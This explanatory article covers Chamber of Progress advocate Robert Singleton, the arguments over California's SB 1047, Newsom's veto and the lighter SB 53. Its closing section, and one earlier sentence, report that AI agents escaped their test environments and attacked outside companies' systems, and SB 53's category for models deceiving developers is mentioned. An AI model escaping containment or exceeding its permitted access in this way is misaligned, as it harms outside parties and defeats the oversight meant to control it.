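# Robert Singleton and Chamber of Progress on SB 1047 and California's AI Bills

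## Who is Robert Singleton, and what did he say about SB 1047?

Robert Singleton is an American technology-policy advocate who represents Chamber of Progress, a tech-industry association, before the California Legislature and in other states. In the summer of 2024 he registered the association's opposition to SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. The bill would have placed safety duties on companies that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote it. The Legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

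Singleton played a minor part in the debate over SB 1047. His known comments on the bill amount to one line, which states a position but gives no reason. His association, Chamber of Progress, did more, mostly in writing.

### His post

The earliest dated document that gives Singleton's title is his *OPPOSE Senate Bill 3591* (2024), testimony of March 6, 2024 against an Illinois bill to make online platforms pay for links to news. He signed it as Director of Policy and Public Affairs, California and US West. His start date is unclear, though CalMatters' *Robert Singleton*, a profile in its database of the California Legislature, lists him as an advocate for 2023–2024.

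He has since been promoted. His slides for New Mexico legislators, *The Case For, and Future of, Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), list him as Senior Director of Policy and Public Affairs, US West. He was also a senior director when he signed Chamber of Progress' *Oppose SB 1580* (2026), a letter to Oregon senators dated February 11, 2026, and his title there again included California.

That letter is the latest firm evidence that he holds the job, so it is unclear whether he still holds it in December 2026. CalMatters' *Chamber Of Progress* lists the group's ten most recent appearances at California hearings, from April to July 2026, all by other people. This is weak evidence that he has left, because a senior director may send others to speak.

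His earlier career is less clear. A Robert Singleton became executive director of the Santa Cruz County Business Council in June 2017, according to Santa Cruz Tech Beat's *Robert Singleton Hired as Business Council Director* (2017). The Chamber of Progress advocate calls Santa Cruz his hometown in the Oregon letter, but no staff page or other reliable source found so far identifies the two as the same man. Civic Intelligence's *ROBERT SINGLETON*, a compilation of nonprofit tax filings, lists the business council and Chamber of Progress under one name, along with a historical society in Astoria and a high-school football club, but it includes a warning that it matches by name only.

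### The group he speaks for

Adam Kovacevich founded Chamber of Progress in 2020 and was its first chief executive. He describes himself in *About Adam*, on his website, as a veteran Democrat in the tech industry. He previously ran government relations for the scooter company Lime across North America and Asia Pacific. The group describes itself in National Law Review's *Chamber of Progress* as "a center-left tech industry policy coalition" and says it is "not just another business group".

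Singleton told the Illinois committee that its news bill would send money to conservative national outlets such as the Daily Caller and Newsmax, even though it was meant to help small local papers. That argument is aimed at Democratic legislators, and a conventional business lobby would be less likely to lead with it.

Large technology companies fund Chamber of Progress. Wikipedia's *Chamber of Progress* lists Amazon, Uber, Meta, Google, Apple, Twitter and StubHub among the funders. The list is probably old, since Twitter changed its name in 2023. In March 2024, Singleton named Google, Snap and Amazon as corporate partners. No complete current list has been found.

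Critics call the group an astroturf operation, meaning a corporate front that passes itself off as a public-interest campaign. The group responds that its partners have no vote on its positions and no veto over them, and that it keeps to its principles when partners disagree. This addresses only formal control, but a group that depends on its partners' money can know what they want without giving them a vote, and Google and Meta were among the companies with the means to train models large enough for SB 1047 to cover. However, Singleton disclosed three of the partners in the Illinois testimony, which a front trying to hide its backers would not do.

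The name causes confusion, because two other "chambers" also fought the bill. All three are separate organizations:

- The California Chamber of Commerce, or CalChamber, is a general business lobby. It led its own coalition against SB 1047 and supplied one of the main opposition witnesses in June.
- The U.S. Chamber of Commerce is the national business lobby. It sent Newsom its own request for a veto, U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), on August 22.
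- Chamber of Progress represents technology companies only. It wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee on March 11, in a letter where Chamber of Progress (2024) predicted less competition and slower innovation. On August 28 it joined NetChoice, TechFreedom, the Bay Area Council and others in asking for a veto, as it announced in Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024).

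### How SB 1047 worked

Everything in the bill turned on the definition of a covered model. From June 2024 a model had to cost at least $100 million to train, a figure that would rise with inflation. It also had to use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training. Wiener told the Assembly privacy committee on June 18 that, as far as anyone knew, no such model existed yet but some soon would; his presentation is in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). An opposition witness from a San Diego weather-forecasting company conceded at the same hearing that the bill would not cover the company's own model. (The witness's worry was about costs trickling down from the big models that small firms build on.)

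Before training a covered model, a company would have had to write a safety protocol, secure the model against theft and build in a way to switch it off. Before release, it would have had to evaluate whether the model could cause or materially help to cause a catastrophe, and then reduce that risk. Wiener stressed that developers would have to mitigate concrete risks, not eliminate every remote one, and that they would not need a license or the state's permission to release a model. But the final text forbade release if an unreasonable risk of catastrophe remained.

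Wiener's short version of catastrophic harm was a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, or damage above $500 million. The final text, which used the term "critical harm", was more exact:

- The weapon had to result in mass casualties.
- The $500 million figure applied to damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and to damage from a model acting with little human oversight in ways that would be crimes if a person did them. Mass casualties from either would also count.
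- A last category took in other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

An ordinary fraud or a defamatory chatbot would have fallen well outside all of this.

The shutdown duty required a developer to be able to halt training and stop every copy of the model under its control. Developers of open models publish the model's internal parameters for anyone to download, and the duty did not cover copies on other people's computers, which the developer cannot recall. Ronak Daylami, who testified for CalChamber in June, still objected that the duty could extend to harmless products built on the model.

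The bill would also have required cloud providers to find out who was buying enough computing power to train a covered model, and it would have protected employees who told the state about dangers. It also proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster that Wiener described as an equalizer for startups, researchers and community groups that cannot afford the hardware.

The California attorney general could sue to enforce the bill. Under the final text, the penalty was up to 10 percent of what the developer had spent on computing power for training for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for a later one. These penalties applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

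Several of these provisions were added late. The version that CalChamber (2024) opposed in early April had developers make a "positive safety determination" before training, in effect a judgment that a model that did not yet exist would lack dangerous abilities. Later amendments changed the bill substantially, mostly in the direction its opponents wanted.

| 2024 | Stage | State of the bill |
|---|---|---|
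| March to early April | Senate Judiciary Committee | Coverage depends on computing power, with no dollar threshold. Developers face a safety determination before training. |
| June | Assembly privacy committee, June 18 | Only models costing at least $100 million to train remain covered. The "limited duty exemption", an early release for models judged safe, disappears, and a plainer list of duties replaces the old structure. A planned state office, the Frontier Model Division, gains power to change the threshold. |
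| July | Assembly Judiciary Committee, July 2 | The $100 million threshold stands. Developer liability and the whistleblower terms, which the privacy committee had left to this one, are the open items. |
| August | Assembly Appropriations Committee and floor | The Frontier Model Division goes, and a smaller board takes over part of its work. Developers must take "reasonable care" where they once had to give "reasonable assurance". Criminal liability for perjury in safety filings goes. The attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm narrows. A company that fine-tunes (further trains) someone else's covered model takes on a developer's duties only if it spends more than $10 million on that. |

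Both of Singleton's appearances came before the August amendments, so the bill he opposed still had the Frontier Model Division, the perjury provision and the stricter standard of care. Chamber of Progress did not change its position after the amendments removed these, and its coalition letter of August 28 asked for a veto.

### His two appearances

The first hearing was on June 18, 2024, before the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, allowed each side two witnesses, with two minutes each. Sneha Revanur of the youth group Encode Justice and Ari Kagan, for Economic Security California Action, spoke for the bill. Daylami and the speaker from the weather company spoke against it. Everyone else could give their name, affiliation and position.

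Singleton followed Khara Boender of the Computer and Communications Industry Association in that line, and his entire statement was, "Robert Singleton with Chamber of Progress, also respectfully opposed."

Singleton opposed SB 1047 without attaching a condition, as did TechNet and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. The speakers for California Life Sciences and for BSA, a software trade group, said they were opposed "unless amended", which signals to a bill's author that a group might change its position. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, declared support if amended. Singleton gave Wiener no stated terms on which his group would become neutral. Little more can be inferred from the wording, since these are set phrases and a group can bargain in private while opposing a bill in public.

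The format almost completely explains why Singleton said so little. The rule wasn't strictly enforced, since one later speaker, a machine-learning engineer named Chris Nicholson, added a sentence about using AI to place nurses in nursing homes during the pandemic. But an advocate who appears before these committees week after week has good reason to follow it. Bauer-Kahan also pointed out that anyone could submit written testimony through the committee's website, where organizations normally give their reasons.

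CalMatters' profile lists a second appearance by Singleton on SB 1047, before the Assembly Judiciary Committee on July 2. The rules were nearly the same as in June. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024) records that the chair, Ash Kalra, opened the day by allowing each side two main witnesses, with about two minutes each, and limiting everyone else to their name, organization and position. There is no evidence that Singleton was one of the two main opposition witnesses, and unless he was, he could only repeat his line from June.

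SB 1047 was one of many issues Singleton handled. The profile shows that he also testified on July 2 about ticket resale and children's use of social media. His appearances a week earlier covered car sharing, payments for journalism and social-media companies' liability for injuries to children, and those in April included one on airport security lanes. The profile counts 14 appearances in all, and the ones it shows cover most of the subjects a consumer technology company might lobby on. That range makes him a generalist who presents his organization's positions, and nothing in his record suggests that he specialized in frontier AI safety.

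There is no known interview, article or social media post in which Singleton says more about SB 1047, though one could exist. Current evidence does not support attributing any particular argument about the bill to him personally. The arguments about open models, startups and developer liability came from the group's letters and the other witnesses.

Singleton's Illinois testimony and Oregon letter each run to four pages, and the letter contains his clearest known statement on AI. Oregon's SB 1580 would have required covered platforms to pay news providers for displaying summaries of their reporting, and Singleton wrote that Google was in practice the only target. He argued that a newspaper's copyright does not extend to the facts in its stories, and that when an AI system turns those facts into a new summary, "the new expression is protected speech." This legal argument concerns the output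 of a search product and does not address whether a developer should test a model for catastrophic risks before releasing it.

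## What was the case against SB 1047, and how did supporters answer it?

Chamber of Progress gave its reasons in two letters, and Singleton signed neither. Todd O'Boyle, the group's senior director for technology policy, signed the first, which Chamber of Progress (2024) sent to the Senate Judiciary Committee on March 11. It addressed the bill as Wiener had introduced it in February. In the second, which NetChoice (2024) posted on its website, eight groups asked Newsom in August to veto the amended bill: the Bay Area Council, Chamber of Progress, Context Fund, Engine, NetChoice, the R Street Institute, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and TechFreedom. They acknowledged that the bill's supporters had accepted several changes in good faith.

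The supporters' answers come mostly from the June and July hearings, so they predate the second letter and often respond to other opponents who made the same points. By August, amendments had addressed much of what O'Boyle complained about in March, but not the objection to regulating developers at all.

### Punishing misuse instead

O'Boyle wrote that the bill regulated model developers "instead of addressing problematic users, or even problematic applications". The August signatories called this the bill's fundamental problem and said amendments could not change it. They quoted eight members of California's congressional delegation, who thought it unreasonable to expect developers to completely control what users do. They wanted laws that hold bad actors directly responsible, and noted that the Legislature was already advancing some.

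Laura Bennett of CalChamber made the same point at the July 2 hearing, according to CalMatters' transcript. She compared the bill to making an engine designer certify that nobody could use the engine to build a dangerous car, and then holding the designer liable for the car. Wiener welcomed the comparison. He said that a person who crashes a plane into a building should answer for it, but that the law also makes plane manufacturers follow safety protocols, which reduce risk without guaranteeing anything. He agreed that users should be responsible too, and pointed to separate bills on deepfakes and algorithmic discrimination.

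Wiener also denied that the bill imposed strict liability, which would make a developer liable for harm even if it had acted reasonably. At the June hearing, which CalMatters also transcribed, he said that people had pressed him to include strict liability, a state license and a right for private parties to sue, and that he had refused. He considered existing tort law far broader because it already let anyone harmed by a model of any size sue the developer for compensation, while SB 1047 let only the attorney general sue.

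He was right about the breadth, but the bill would have added to tort law without replacing any of it, as he confirmed when Assemblymember Joe Patterson asked. In June he also understated the liability the bill would create, saying that a developer who had done the safety evaluation would be protected. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required reasonable care over safeguards as well as testing, and a violation that injured a single person could have brought a penalty.

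Even so, a law against misuse does little to stop someone willing to cause mass casualties, and only the developer can test a model before anyone else has it. The bill also covered models that cause damage while acting with little human oversight, in which case there may be no bad actor to punish. O'Boyle dismissed that possibility as fiction, and the August letter does not discuss it.

### Theoretical harms

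In March, O'Boyle said the bill forced developers into "speculative fiction" about "machines run amok". The August signatories called the harms "entirely theoretical" and said there was no real-world example of anyone misusing a foundation model (a general-purpose model that others build on) to cause a mass-casualty event.

This is weak evidence against a bill aimed at models that did not exist yet. Ari Kagan, who testified for one of the sponsors in June, conceded that current models did not pose these risks but said the next generation might. Supporters and opponents mainly disagreed about whether to act before the risks appeared.

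Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-founded the data company Databricks, argued for waiting. He told the July hearing that legislators were regulating hypothetical risks with hypothetical tests. He wanted the state to fund research into credible benchmarks, and expected public and commercial pressure to make developers use them. If that failed, the state could impose mandates later. He said that nobody regulated cars in 1900. Wiener replied that a massive number of people had died by the time regulation came in the 1960s.

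Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued for acting before harm occurs. The center's sister organization co-sponsored the bill. He said that society had failed to get ahead of the risks of social media and that voluntary commitments were not a reliable substitute for law. He cited the departure of safety staff from OpenAI and reports that Meta had disbanded its responsible-AI team. The bill, he argued, would give companies an incentive to do what they had already promised at the White House and at a summit in Seoul.

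Wiener had cited the same promises in June. He said that even if every company meant to keep them, nobody knew who would be running those companies in five years, or what pressure for profit they would be under. The promises undercut the claim that safety testing was impossible, but they don't fully answer Stoica's objection, because a company can sincerely promise to run tests that turn out to be poor.

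The objection also did not account for a limit that was in the bill from the start. The original bill, California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), counted a capability as hazardous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model. The final text went further and excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Both provisions addressed marginal risk, the danger a new technology adds to what already exists. O'Boyle urged regulators to consider marginal risk in a July letter to the Justice Department about competition in AI, which did not mention SB 1047. That letter, from Chamber of Progress (2024), noted that much supposedly harmful AI output was already available online.

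### The study behind the "theoretical" claim

The August signatories cited one piece of research, which they quoted as concluding that language models "cannot learn independently or acquire new skills" and therefore pose no existential threat. Their footnote leads to a ScienceDaily news summary, and the quoted sentence nearly matches the opening of the University of Bath's press release, *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024).

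The researchers, from the University of Bath and the Technical University of Darmstadt, ran thousands of experiments on tasks that were new to the models. Earlier work had treated success at such tasks as a sign of "emergent abilities", unplanned skills that appear as models get larger. The team attributed the results to memory, command of language and in-context learning, in which a model completes a task by following examples in its prompt. They concluded that complex reasoning had not emerged and that models were highly unlikely to gain it.

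The letter was faithful to the policy view of Harish Tayyar Madabushi, who co-wrote the study. He said at the time that regulation based on existential threats would be premature, and he took the same position in *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity* (Tayyar Madabushi, 2025). Iryna Gurevych, who led the team, was more careful, saying that the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all".

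More importantly, the study has little bearing on most of what SB 1047 covered. The bill applied to harms involving mass casualties or $500 million in damage, even if they did not threaten humanity's existence. A model can also help someone build a weapon without any initiative of its own, by following that person's instructions, and the researchers expected models to get better at following instructions. At most, their findings counted against the bill's category for models acting with little oversight.

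Later research has also weakened the claim about new skills. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) tested its effect on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The trained models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on, and puzzles whose solutions had an unfamiliar structure, though they stayed weak on some lopsided structures. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports a similar result for problems built by combining simpler ones. After training on two-part problems, the smallest model tested solved about 69 percent of three-part problems, compared with about 40 percent after ordinary reinforcement learning. The largest model solved about 78 percent, compared with about 58 percent.

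Researchers trained these models, so a defender of the study could fairly reply that the models still did not learn independently. But that reply doesn't support the letter's case against SB 1047, because the bill would have regulated the companies that do the training. Neither experiment involved weapons or cyberattacks, so neither shows that a catastrophe is likely. Developers have since disclosed that their models broke into real outside systems during security tests, which makes the risk of cyberattacks look less theoretical than it did in 2024.

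### Certifying a model before training it

O'Boyle's complaint about timing was better founded. To make the original bill's "positive safety determination" before training, developers had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one, even after later modification. They also had to certify this under penalty of perjury. O'Boyle called it "effectively impossible" because nobody knows what a model can do before training it.

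He was probably right about the most advanced models. The original text let a developer make the determination if its model would score lower on all relevant benchmarks than a model already judged safe. A company trying to build the world's most capable model could hardly promise that.

But he was wrong to suggest that failing this test would stop development. A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model if it first took the bill's main precautions and no unreasonable risk remained. It could then test the finished model and try again to make the determination, or release the model with reasonable safeguards. The determination only exempted developers from these duties. O'Boyle's "every conceivable harm" was also an exaggeration, since the original bill limited hazardous capabilities to catastrophes on roughly the same scale as those in the final text.

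The Legislature changed this part of the bill more than any other that the March letter attacked. *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) shows that by mid-April the determination had become a "limited duty exemption", which developers could claim but did not have to consider. A later version on LegiPlex required "reasonable assurance" that the model was safe, a softer standard than ruling out the possibility of danger. The June amendments removed the exemption. The final text required developers to test the model itself only before release, when O'Boyle's objection no longer applied.

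The perjury clause stayed in the bill longer. Chamber of Progress' campaign page *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, which opposed an earlier version of the bill, warned that California punishes perjury with up to four years in prison. Wiener replied in July that the clause would apply only to deliberate lies, as on a driver's license application, but the August amendments removed it.

The page also borrowed an example from Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center. In it, a hacker writes his own malicious code and asks a model only for a polished email that will trick wastewater plant staff into giving up their passwords. Ball feared that the developer might face a perjury investigation. The final text made an investigation, for perjury or otherwise, very unlikely, because its cyberattack category covered only attacks that a model conducted or gave precise instructions for.

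### When another company fine-tunes the model

O'Boyle also objected that developers would be held responsible for what third parties did to their models. He quoted a clause that counted a capability as hazardous even if it appeared only after fine-tuning by outside experts "intending to demonstrate those abilities". That clause was about testing, in which experts often deliberately draw out a model's worst behavior. But other parts of the original bill did support his reading.

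Suppose company A trains a covered model and releases it for anyone to download. Company B fine-tunes it, and a criminal uses B's version to attack a power grid, causing $600 million in damage.

Under the original text, B's version counted as a derivative model no matter how much B had changed it, and B had almost no duties. A had to put reasonable safeguards in place to stop people from causing critical harm with its model or any derivative, and to set reasonable requirements for companies like B. If A had neglected these duties, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labor, as well as damages for the victims. If A had met them, the attack alone would not have made it liable under the bill.

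The final text divided responsibility according to how much work B had done:

| B's fine-tuning | Who answers under the original text | Who answers under the final text |
|---|---|---|
| Costs over $10 million and uses at least 3 × 10^25 operations | A, if it neglected its safeguards | B, as the developer of a new covered model. A could still answer for carelessness with its own model. |
| Costs over $10 million but uses fewer operations | A, if it neglected its safeguards | A, if it failed to take reasonable care |
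| Costs $10 million or less | A, if it neglected its safeguards | Probably A, if it failed to take reasonable care, but the wording is unclear |

The last row shows what looks like a drafting error. The final text counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so a copy fine-tuned for less literally fits neither definition. When testing its own model, A would still have had to consider what others might do to it. The criminal would have faced prosecution under either text, and the victims could have sued A or B under tort law.

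Wiener told the July hearing that the original developer was no longer responsible once fine-tuning passed a certain threshold, because the result was in effect a new model. This answered O'Boyle's objection for large modifications but not for small ones, which are the cheapest way to remove a model's safeguards.

### Derivative models and incumbents

But O'Boyle also argued that the bill's exemption for derivative models gave special treatment to the largest companies' models and to anything built on them. A startup would have had many more duties if it trained its own large model than if it built on an existing one. He predicted fewer new models and stronger incumbents.

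Derivatives were exempt largely because the original developer, often one of those incumbents, had the duties for them. O'Boyle could, without contradiction, have asked for the duties to move to whoever did the fine-tuning, which would have addressed both complaints. The final text moved the duties only when the fine-tuning passed both thresholds.

The concern about startups was stronger in March than later. The original bill had no minimum training cost, and it covered models that performed about as well as those above the computing threshold, so it could have applied to a small company as training became cheaper. The later $100 million threshold removed most of that risk, although a startup with enough money to compete at the frontier would still have had the same duties as Google.

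Wiener also argued that the bill helped startups. It required cloud providers to publish their prices, and it created CalCompute, the public computing cluster, which O'Boyle praised in March. This argument weakened over the summer, as the final text dropped the pricing rule and provided only for a framework for CalCompute, which the August signatories called "a mere feasibility study".

### The cloud-price threshold

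The August letter's most technical objection was about how to calculate that $100 million. The bill used the "average market prices of cloud compute" at the start of training. The signatories pointed out that this average is hard to know because large customers negotiate private discounts. A company that paid $85 million for computing that costs others $110 million on average would be over the threshold, but might not be able to tell.

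The bill had no such threshold when O'Boyle wrote in March. The formula appears in the June analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee and stayed in the final text, so no amendment resolved the objection. But the formula would have mattered only to companies near the threshold, and the bill let developers make their own assessment as long as it was reasonable. The maximum penalty would also have been calculated from the same average, which the signatories did not mention.

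Opponents had a weaker argument when they claimed that developers would be "subject to regulatory whim" because a state agency could revise the definition of a covered model. The agency could change only the amounts of computing power in the definition and, as the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech noted, could not adjust the dollar threshold. A newly trained model that cost less than $100 million would have stayed outside the bill whatever the agency did.

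A different coalition made a better objection to the threshold in a letter on the website of the International Center for Law & Economics. It pointed out that computing costs fall quickly, so one company might train a model just above the threshold and take on the bill's duties, while a competitor trained an equivalent model six months later for less and avoided them. The final text did not address this problem.

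### Costs and leaving California

Both letters predicted the bill would damage California's technology industry, and the campaign page said companies would flee the state, taking their tax revenue with them. Stoica told the July hearing that within a year everyone would be using open models from overseas, probably from China, and that researchers would go where they faced fewer limits.

Neither letter gave a figure for the cost of compliance. In June, Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and took no position on the bill, estimated that safety testing took weeks and cost from hundreds of thousands to several million dollars, a single-digit percentage of a $100 million training run. His estimate covered only testing, not the annual outside audits that the final bill required from 2026.

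Wiener responded to the threat that developers would leave California by noting that the bill applied to companies doing business in the state, wherever they trained their models. A developer that moved to Miami would still have had to comply unless it gave up its California customers. He added that opponents of the state's data-privacy law had made the same prediction, and that companies had stayed.

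This refutes the claim that companies could escape the bill by moving, but a cost that applies wherever a company is based can still discourage investment. In his July letter to the Justice Department, O'Boyle argued that the prospect of civil penalties deters venture capital from AI startups. He cited a 2019 paper on the legal climate for internet intermediaries, which is at best indirect evidence about AI. Patterson, who liked the idea of testing, also worried that the penalties might drive investment away. Wiener replied that the attorney general had enough staff to sue only in the most extreme cases.

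The August signatories also warned against following Europe, and wrote that some of the bill's mandates exceeded those of the EU's AI Act, but did not say which. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the June hearing, believed companies would have to do significantly more to comply with the European law. When she asked CalChamber's Ronak Daylami about it, Daylami said she had been told the bill went further in some respects, but had not had time to compare the two.

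## Did the veto and SB 53 meet the group's objections?

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, a month after Chamber of Progress and seven other groups asked him to, but he agreed with only part of their argument. A year later he signed a lighter law by the same senator, SB 53. SB 53 left out most of what Chamber of Progress had objected to in 2024, but the group still opposed it.

### Newsom's reasons

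In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) made two main complaints about the bill's coverage. First, it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". Second, it did not account for how people used a model, so a large system would face strict standards even for its most basic functions, whether or not it handled sensitive data or made critical decisions.

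Newsom's complaint about use is close to Todd O'Boyle's view that the state should target harmful applications. Newsom also shared the group's worry about innovation and wanted severe consequences for bad actors. But his complaint about size conflicts with O'Boyle's position, because a bill that covered small, dangerous models would reach more companies, including the startups O'Boyle wanted to protect.

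Senator Wiener replied in a statement that Newsom had faulted the bill both for doing too little and for going too far. The two complaints are consistent if Newsom wanted rules based on risk instead of size. However, someone has to test a model to learn how risky it is, and SB 1047 used size only to decide which developers had to run the tests.

Newsom rejected the argument that regulation should wait. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with anyone who saw "no problem here to solve". He thought California might be right to act alone if Congress did not act. But he first wanted better evidence about where AI capabilities were heading.

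Newsom did not mention fine-tuning, derivative models or the cloud-price formula, so the veto did not settle whether the group was right about them. The influence of the group's letter is also hard to judge. SiliconANGLE's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom shoots down divisive AI safety bill SB 1047* (2024) describes intense lobbying by technology companies, venture capital firms, Hollywood actors and politicians such as Nancy Pelosi.

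Neither Singleton nor Chamber of Progress has a known response to the veto. The California Chamber of Commerce's president, Jennifer Barrera, responded by thanking Newsom and calling AI safety regulation critical, but she said this bill would have stifled innovation (CalChamber, 2024).

### From the working group to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to supply the evidence he had asked for. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. They published their final report on June 17, 2025. It endorsed no particular bill, but one of its findings gave little support to anyone who wanted to wait. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Wiener's office, quotes the report's finding that evidence of weapons risks and of concerns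 about losing control of models had grown since the March draft.

The report did adopt one idea that O'Boyle had pressed on the Justice Department in 2024, which was that policymakers should focus on marginal risk, meaning the risk AI adds beyond that of older technologies such as search engines. It also compared AI companies with tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about smoking and cancer. Because developers know the most about their own models, the working group wanted them to disclose their risk assessments. It also wanted a system for reporting incidents.

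In April 2025, SB 53 still covered only whistleblowers and CalCompute, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). On July 9, Wiener announced amendments based on the working group's recommendations. The youth group now called Encode AI (2025), a co-sponsor of the bill, welcomed them. A week later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) proposed adding annual outside audits from 2030.

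The September amendments removed the audits and cut SB 53's maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A second analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) of September 11, explains that these and other changes were meant to meet opponents' concerns. SB 1047's percentage-based penalties had no fixed maximum.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model using more than 10^26 operations. Its heavier duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

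- A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework describes how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, uses outside evaluators and protects its models from theft. The company must review it every year.
- When it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments. Smaller frontier developers publish only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses.
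- Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. These stay confidential.
- All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.
- Employees who work on these risks can report serious dangers or violations without retaliation, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel.

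The attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations, but the law sets no standard for how safe a model must be. Each developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, so a company could comply with a weak framework if it published and followed it.

| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in training cost | Over 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue |
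| Harm in view | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Testing and safeguards | Reasonable care, with release forbidden if an unreasonable risk remained | Whatever the developer's published framework promises |
| Shutdown ability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Annual from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days |
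| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected, but only employees who work on safety risks |
| Changes to coverage | A state agency could change the computing thresholds | The Department of Technology advises and the Legislature decides |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent | $1 million |
| CalCompute | Framework only | Framework only |

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, argued that SB 1047 mostly required companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. That describes SB 53 better, because under SB 1047 a court could have decided that a company's policy was not good enough.

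### Which objections still applied

Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed SB 53 outright, and both of the Assembly committee's analyses list them as opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association opposed the bill unless it was amended. The Business Software Alliance (BSA) had also opposed it outright in August, in *Senate Bill 53* (2025).

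No known letter or testimony explains Chamber of Progress's position on SB 53, so its reasons and the name of the person who submitted the position are unclear. Nothing connects the position to Singleton personally. The group's 2024 objections can still be checked against the new law to see how well they fit.

The group's main objection, that the state should punish misuse instead of regulating developers, still applies to SB 53, since every duty in the law falls on developers. But the objection is weaker than it was against SB 1047. Wiener's office said that SB 53 creates no new liability for harm caused by AI, so a developer is not liable under it for a customer's crime. The developer mostly has to disclose what it knows, which nobody else can do for it.

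The group could also argue that the harms are still theoretical, because SB 53, like SB 1047, is about catastrophes. That is a reasonable argument against making companies pay for safeguards they may not need, but a poor one against disclosure, because test results and incident reports are how the state would find out whether the risks are real.

Most of the other objections no longer applied:

- Developers do not have to certify anything before training. The law penalizes false statements about catastrophic risk, but not those made reasonably and in good faith.
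- A developer has no duty to stop outsiders from misusing a fine-tuned copy, beyond what its own framework promises.
- Revenue replaces the training-cost threshold, so companies no longer have to guess the average price of cloud computing.
- The $500 million line puts the heavier duties on the incumbents that O'Boyle thought SB 1047 would favor.
- No agency can change who is covered, which removes the complaint about "regulatory whim".

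O'Boyle's 2024 letter for Chamber of Progress also warned that SB 1047 threatened AI's benefits, such as new treatments for Alzheimer's and lessons in which students talk with historical figures. Publishing a safety framework seems unlikely to endanger either.

Some burdens remained. The CTA (2025), a consumer-technology trade group, told Newsom in August that the timing and scope of the transparency reports could hurt companies competitively. The law lets developers redact trade secrets, which addresses much of this concern but not the cost of preparing the reports.

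Chamber of Progress may have objected to any state regulation of model development, however light. It may also have softened its view too late for the committee to record the change. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions on the final amendments, which had appeared the week before.

Anthropic supported SB 53. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED in *Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* that the bill would force companies to be transparent about how they test for catastrophic risks, which Anthropic already did. This suggests that a leading developer can afford to comply. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic's competitors, since a company loses little by supporting a rule it already follows.

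Other critics thought SB 53 did too little. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) cites the working group's statement that "Transparency alone is insufficient".

### The 2026 measures

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and attacked outside companies' systems. SB 53 probably did not require reports of most such incidents. It counts a loss of control only if someone is killed or injured, and a catastrophic cyberattack only if the harm is enormous. A separate category covers models that deceive their developers. The July 2025 draft had also counted a loss of control that damaged property, but the September amendments removed that provision to satisfy opponents, leaving a gap that mattered within a year.

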